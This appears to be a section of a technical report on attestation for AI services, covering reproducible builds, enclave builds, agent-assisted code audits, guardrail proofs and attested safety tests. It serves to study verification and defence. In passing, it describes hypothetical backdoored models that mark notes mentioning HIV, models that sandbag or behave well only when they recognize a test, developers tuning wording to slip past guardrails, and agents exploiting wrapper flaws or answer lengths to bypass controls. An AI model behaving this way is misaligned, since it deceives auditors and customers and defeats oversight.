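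### Rebuilding the image from source

A reproducible build lets a reviewer link the source code they read to the hash in a log entry, because anyone who repeats the build gets the same binary, byte for byte. The clinic's auditor can download the source, follow the published build steps, and check that the resulting PCR0 matches the log. To make this possible, the developer has to fix the version of every tool and library and remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps.

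*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) lists three strong assumptions behind this method: the person checking has all the build tools, an environment that behaves identically each time, and about as much computing power as the original build took. According to *Attestable builds* (2025), the method is also effective only if independent builders continuously compare their results with the released software.

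AWS supplies part of every Nitro image already compiled, including the usual kernel, start-up program and driver. AWS states in its notes that these files are built from public code, but Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that it had "no way to verify this claim". In August 2025, AWS published a guide to combining reproducible builds with Nitro Enclaves so that customers need not rely on one vendor. Anyone can repeat such a build, but customers still rely on AWS for the attestation, which only AWS signs.

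Rebuilding does not reveal a corrupted compiler, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same corrupted binary and the hashes match. Distrust addresses this with StageX, a Linux distribution whose developers build the compilers from source.

#### Building inside an enclave

If a program is too hard to reproduce, the developer can build it inside an enclave. *Kettle* (2026) describes a design in which trusted software in the enclave hashes the source before the build, runs the build in a sandbox, and hashes the result. The enclave then signs both hashes. The clinic can check the signature without repeating the build, but it has to trust the hardware that ran it. Kettle's own software is reproducible, so outsiders can at least check the software that runs the build.

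This also works for secret source code. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the enclave that builds the program signs a hash of

*d* = (*H*(source), *H*(build settings), measurement)

The clinic learns that source code with a certain hash produced the program it is connected to, without seeing the code or the program. This helps only if somebody the clinic trusts has read the source with that hash.

### Who reviewed the source

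Reproducible builds show which source code produced a program, and transparency logs show that the operator released it publicly. Neither shows that the code is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

Xie and colleagues want customers to do this themselves, with help from their coding assistants. The steps are to audit the source, reproduce the build, pin the measurement (store it as the only acceptable one) and attest each session. To make the audit feasible, they kept the trusted relay to 851 lines in five files. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway.

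To test the idea, they planted ten flaws, each breaking one of the relay's security rules, and asked two coding agents to find them. OpenAI's Codex found eight. It missed a destination whose host and path did not match, and a case where the host controlled the choice of model inside the request. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. Neither agent reported a flaw in the clean version.

The trial was small. An agent that finds only 74% of such flaws would still find ten out of ten about 5% of the time, and testing a single clean version provides little evidence about the rate of false alarms. The flaws were also separate from one another and in a minimal piece of code. A dishonest developer would try to hide a flaw, perhaps by spreading it over several files or putting it in the underlying Linux system. Xie and colleagues call the results "calibration evidence" that coding agents can review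 a small relay, and do not present them as proof that an audit is complete. They also note that no automatic check can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, so someone must read the code or prove a narrower property of it.

Larger services take much more work. WhatsApp's AI service, for example, took its auditors a combined 12 weeks.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that an operator that keeps its code secret can prove that some program ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot convince anyone that the program is trustworthy. The survey describes a possible solution in which a language model inside an enclave reads the secret code, looks for backdoors and known vulnerabilities, and scores it. The enclave signs the score together with the code's hash. The clinic would then depend on the reviewing model's competence, and the code's author could try to mislead that model with comments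 in the code.

### What happens after launch

PCR0 stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug after launch, or if the program loads a harmful system prompt.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, give examples that are specific to AI. An attacker could replace a model's weights after the program has hashed them, or send a request to a smaller, cheaper model on the same machine. Their system, EVOLVE, is meant to detect this in a confidential virtual machine:

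1. Before deployment, the developer compiles the AI program with a tool that redirects its memory writes through a monitor. The tool leaves out writes to the program's own stack. It also redirects calls whose destination the program only works out while running.
2. The customer asks for a particular operation, such as running a certain model on a certain input.
3. The monitor allows only code belonging to that operation to write the output. It keeps a flag that starts at 1 and changes to 0 at the first violation.
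4. The attestation covers the input, the output and the flag.

On Intel TDX, requests took on average 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks, both of which are far simpler than a language model. A flag of 1 shows only that the right model produced the output without interference, so the output may still be wrong.

Similarly, when a gateway forwards prompts to several providers, measuring its program does not show which provider handled a given request. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, the customer sends a contract with each request, such as "start with provider A, and use B only if A times out". The enclave follows the contract and signs a record of every attempt. If the record shows that the enclave went straight to B, the customer's software rejects the result.

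### What a hash of the weights leaves open

Suppose the first five links hold, and PCR16 contains the hash of model A, which the clinic has approved. The clinic then knows exactly which 7 billion weights will produce its summary, but not what the summary will be. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the line that writes to a log and work out when it runs. Nobody can yet read a model's weights this way, so people learn how a model behaves mainly by running it.

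Testing a model can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, while a typical test contains a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. If a model were trained to add invisible characters to its answer whenever a note mentions HIV, its hash would not reveal this, and the model would pass every test that doesn't include such a note. The same weights can also give different answers to the same question, because most services choose tokens partly at random.

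The operator can offer further evidence by checking every answer with a filter and proving that the filter ran, or by testing the model in advance and proving the result.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Users normally have only the developer's word that an AI agent has one. Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail to supply proof, using a Nitro enclave:

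1. The developer builds an image that contains an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program. The wrapper passes everything that enters or leaves the agent through the guardrail. The enclave's measurement covers both.
2. After launch, the developer loads its private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. A user sends a question *x*, and the agent produces a response *r* under the guardrail's control.
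4. The wrapper computes a commitment, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and requests an attestation document that contains it.
5. The user checks AWS's signature, compares the measurement with that of the open-source program, and recomputes *d* from the question and the response.

The developer may leave *x* out of the hash, but could then pass off a genuine response to one question as the answer to another.

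Jin and colleagues tested the checks by tampering with the system. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These results confirm that the implementation works, but the tests covered only attacks that hashes and signatures are designed to stop.

The delay measurements used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks facts by searching the web.

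| Task | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Response in the same test | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38% |
| Loki check | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Response in the same test | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 25% |

Creating the attestation added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small one that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the enclave's whole system has to fit in memory.

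In these experiments, the agent and the guardrails called language models hosted by outside companies. Llama Guard 3 was one of those models, so the attestation proved that the enclave had requested a safety check but not which model had carried it out. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those companies.

The guardrail also made many mistakes. On a set of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content. The F1 score combines the two:

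F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

It missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Each missed message could have come with a valid proof. Loki did better at spotting false statements, with an F1 of 0.76.

Jin and colleagues warn that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". The guardrail has to be open source so that users can check its measurement, but this lets a malicious developer practise on a private copy until they find wording that gets past it. A financial news agent could then give false advice with a valid proof attached. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To reduce this risk, the researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts, not code.

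### Attesting a test result

A company may claim that its model passed a safety test, but customers cannot tell whether the company ran the test honestly or whether they are using the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues' design addresses both problems. It also keeps the weights secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train the model on them.

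1. **Preparation (optional):** an enclave compresses the model so that it needs less memory, and signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
2. **Audit:** the company and the auditor each verify an enclave, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs the result *R* together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. This statement goes into a public log.
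3. **Use:** another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. It can sign each answer along with the prompt, the model's hash and *R*.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, on four cores in a Nitro enclave. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those of the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU.

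| | Compressed model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure is for the same processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

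An attested score has the same statistical limits as any other score. With 500 questions, the margin of error on 51.4% is about 4.4 percentage points, and the difference between the two rates of toxic answers amounts to roughly one answer.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could deploy the full model and treat the compressed model's audit as a valid approximation. The signed hashes from the preparation step would prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the two models' scores on the knowledge questions differed by 7.5 points, partly because the set-ups also handled different lengths of text.

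Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in tests. A model might instead behave well only when it recognizes a test. The audited and deployed weights would be identical, so the hashes would match. Keeping the questions secret prevents the company from training on them, but the model might still recognize the style of a test.

### Property attestation

Testing a model in an enclave is one form of property attestation, which shows that a model or dataset has a certain property without revealing the file itself. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, presented the first framework of this kind for machine learning that uses enclave hardware. To attest accuracy, a program in an Intel SGX enclave runs the model on a test set of *N* labelled examples and computes

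accuracy = correct answers / *N*

The enclave then signs the accuracy together with the hashes of the model and the test set. Laminator can also attest the make-up of the training data, the training process, and the model's fairness and resistance to manipulated inputs. For a single use of the model, it signs the hashes of the input, the model and the output.

The clinic would have to combine several of these statements. A signed record that model A wrote the summary is useful only if the clinic knows how good A is, so the clinic also needs an accuracy statement with the same model hash. The accuracy means little unless the test set resembles the clinic's own notes. Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from trusted organizations to establish this, so the clinic still depends on someone's judgment about the data.

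Laminator's largest test model had 14.7 million weights. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models with up to 8 billion weights, on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. For a conversation, the system signs the hash of the answer along with hashes of the question, previous messages, tokenizer and model, because the answer depends on all of these inputs.

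Large datasets caused a difficulty. They stay on a disk that the host controls, so the host could change a record after the enclave had measured it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the individual hashes together:

*h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*)

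The product, computed in a finite number system, does not depend on the order of multiplication, but each record's number is part of its hash, so the result changes if the host swaps two records. Common operations slowed by less than 11%, but the multiplication can add much more time. Analyzing a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74%. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the enclave could hash it once in the ordinary way, and the extra time was negligible.

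### Files, test results and future actions

| What the enclave attests | What a valid attestation shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A file | The enclave loaded these weights | How the model behaves |
| A test result | These weights got this score on these questions | How they do on other questions |
| A past answer | This model or filter handled this question and gave this answer | Whether the answer is right |
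| A future action | Nothing, since the enclave can sign only what has already happened | What the model will do |

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) comes closest to attesting behavior. It presents a system for AI agents on supercomputers, also named AEGIS but unrelated to the router. The system attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its assigned job, so it too covers only actions the agent has already taken.

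The code around a model can still limit its future actions, and attestation can prove that this code is in place. For example, the AEGIS router can send prompts only to destinations fixed in its image. If the clinic's enclave gives the model no tools and sends its output only to the clinic, the model cannot email the note to anyone, whatever it writes. It could still pass information to the parent through the length of its answers, unless the program pads them.

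### What attestation rules out

Some operators cheat. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* cites a study of 428 routers for language models, which found that some inserted malicious code into the models' tool calls or accessed credentials the researchers had planted as bait. In one case, money left a wallet the researchers controlled. Other studies found that companies reselling access to AI models made deceptive claims about which model customers were getting.

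Attestation prevents an operator from making such substitutions without the customer knowing, as long as the customer checks every connection and the program measures its model. It also catches accidental errors, such as deploying the wrong version.

Attestation lets outsiders check claims about software. A clinic cannot test an operator's promise in a privacy policy not to log the clinic's notes. If the operator publishes its source code and provides a reproducible build and an attestation, outsiders can look for the logging code. A public log of releases also makes it hard for the operator to deny later that it released that version. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to show in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car was the one auditors had tested.

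A safety test of model A does little for the clinic if the operator can switch to model B the next day. Attestation lets the clinic confirm that it is using the model the auditor tested. The clinic then depends more on the quality of the test than on the operator's honesty about which model is running.
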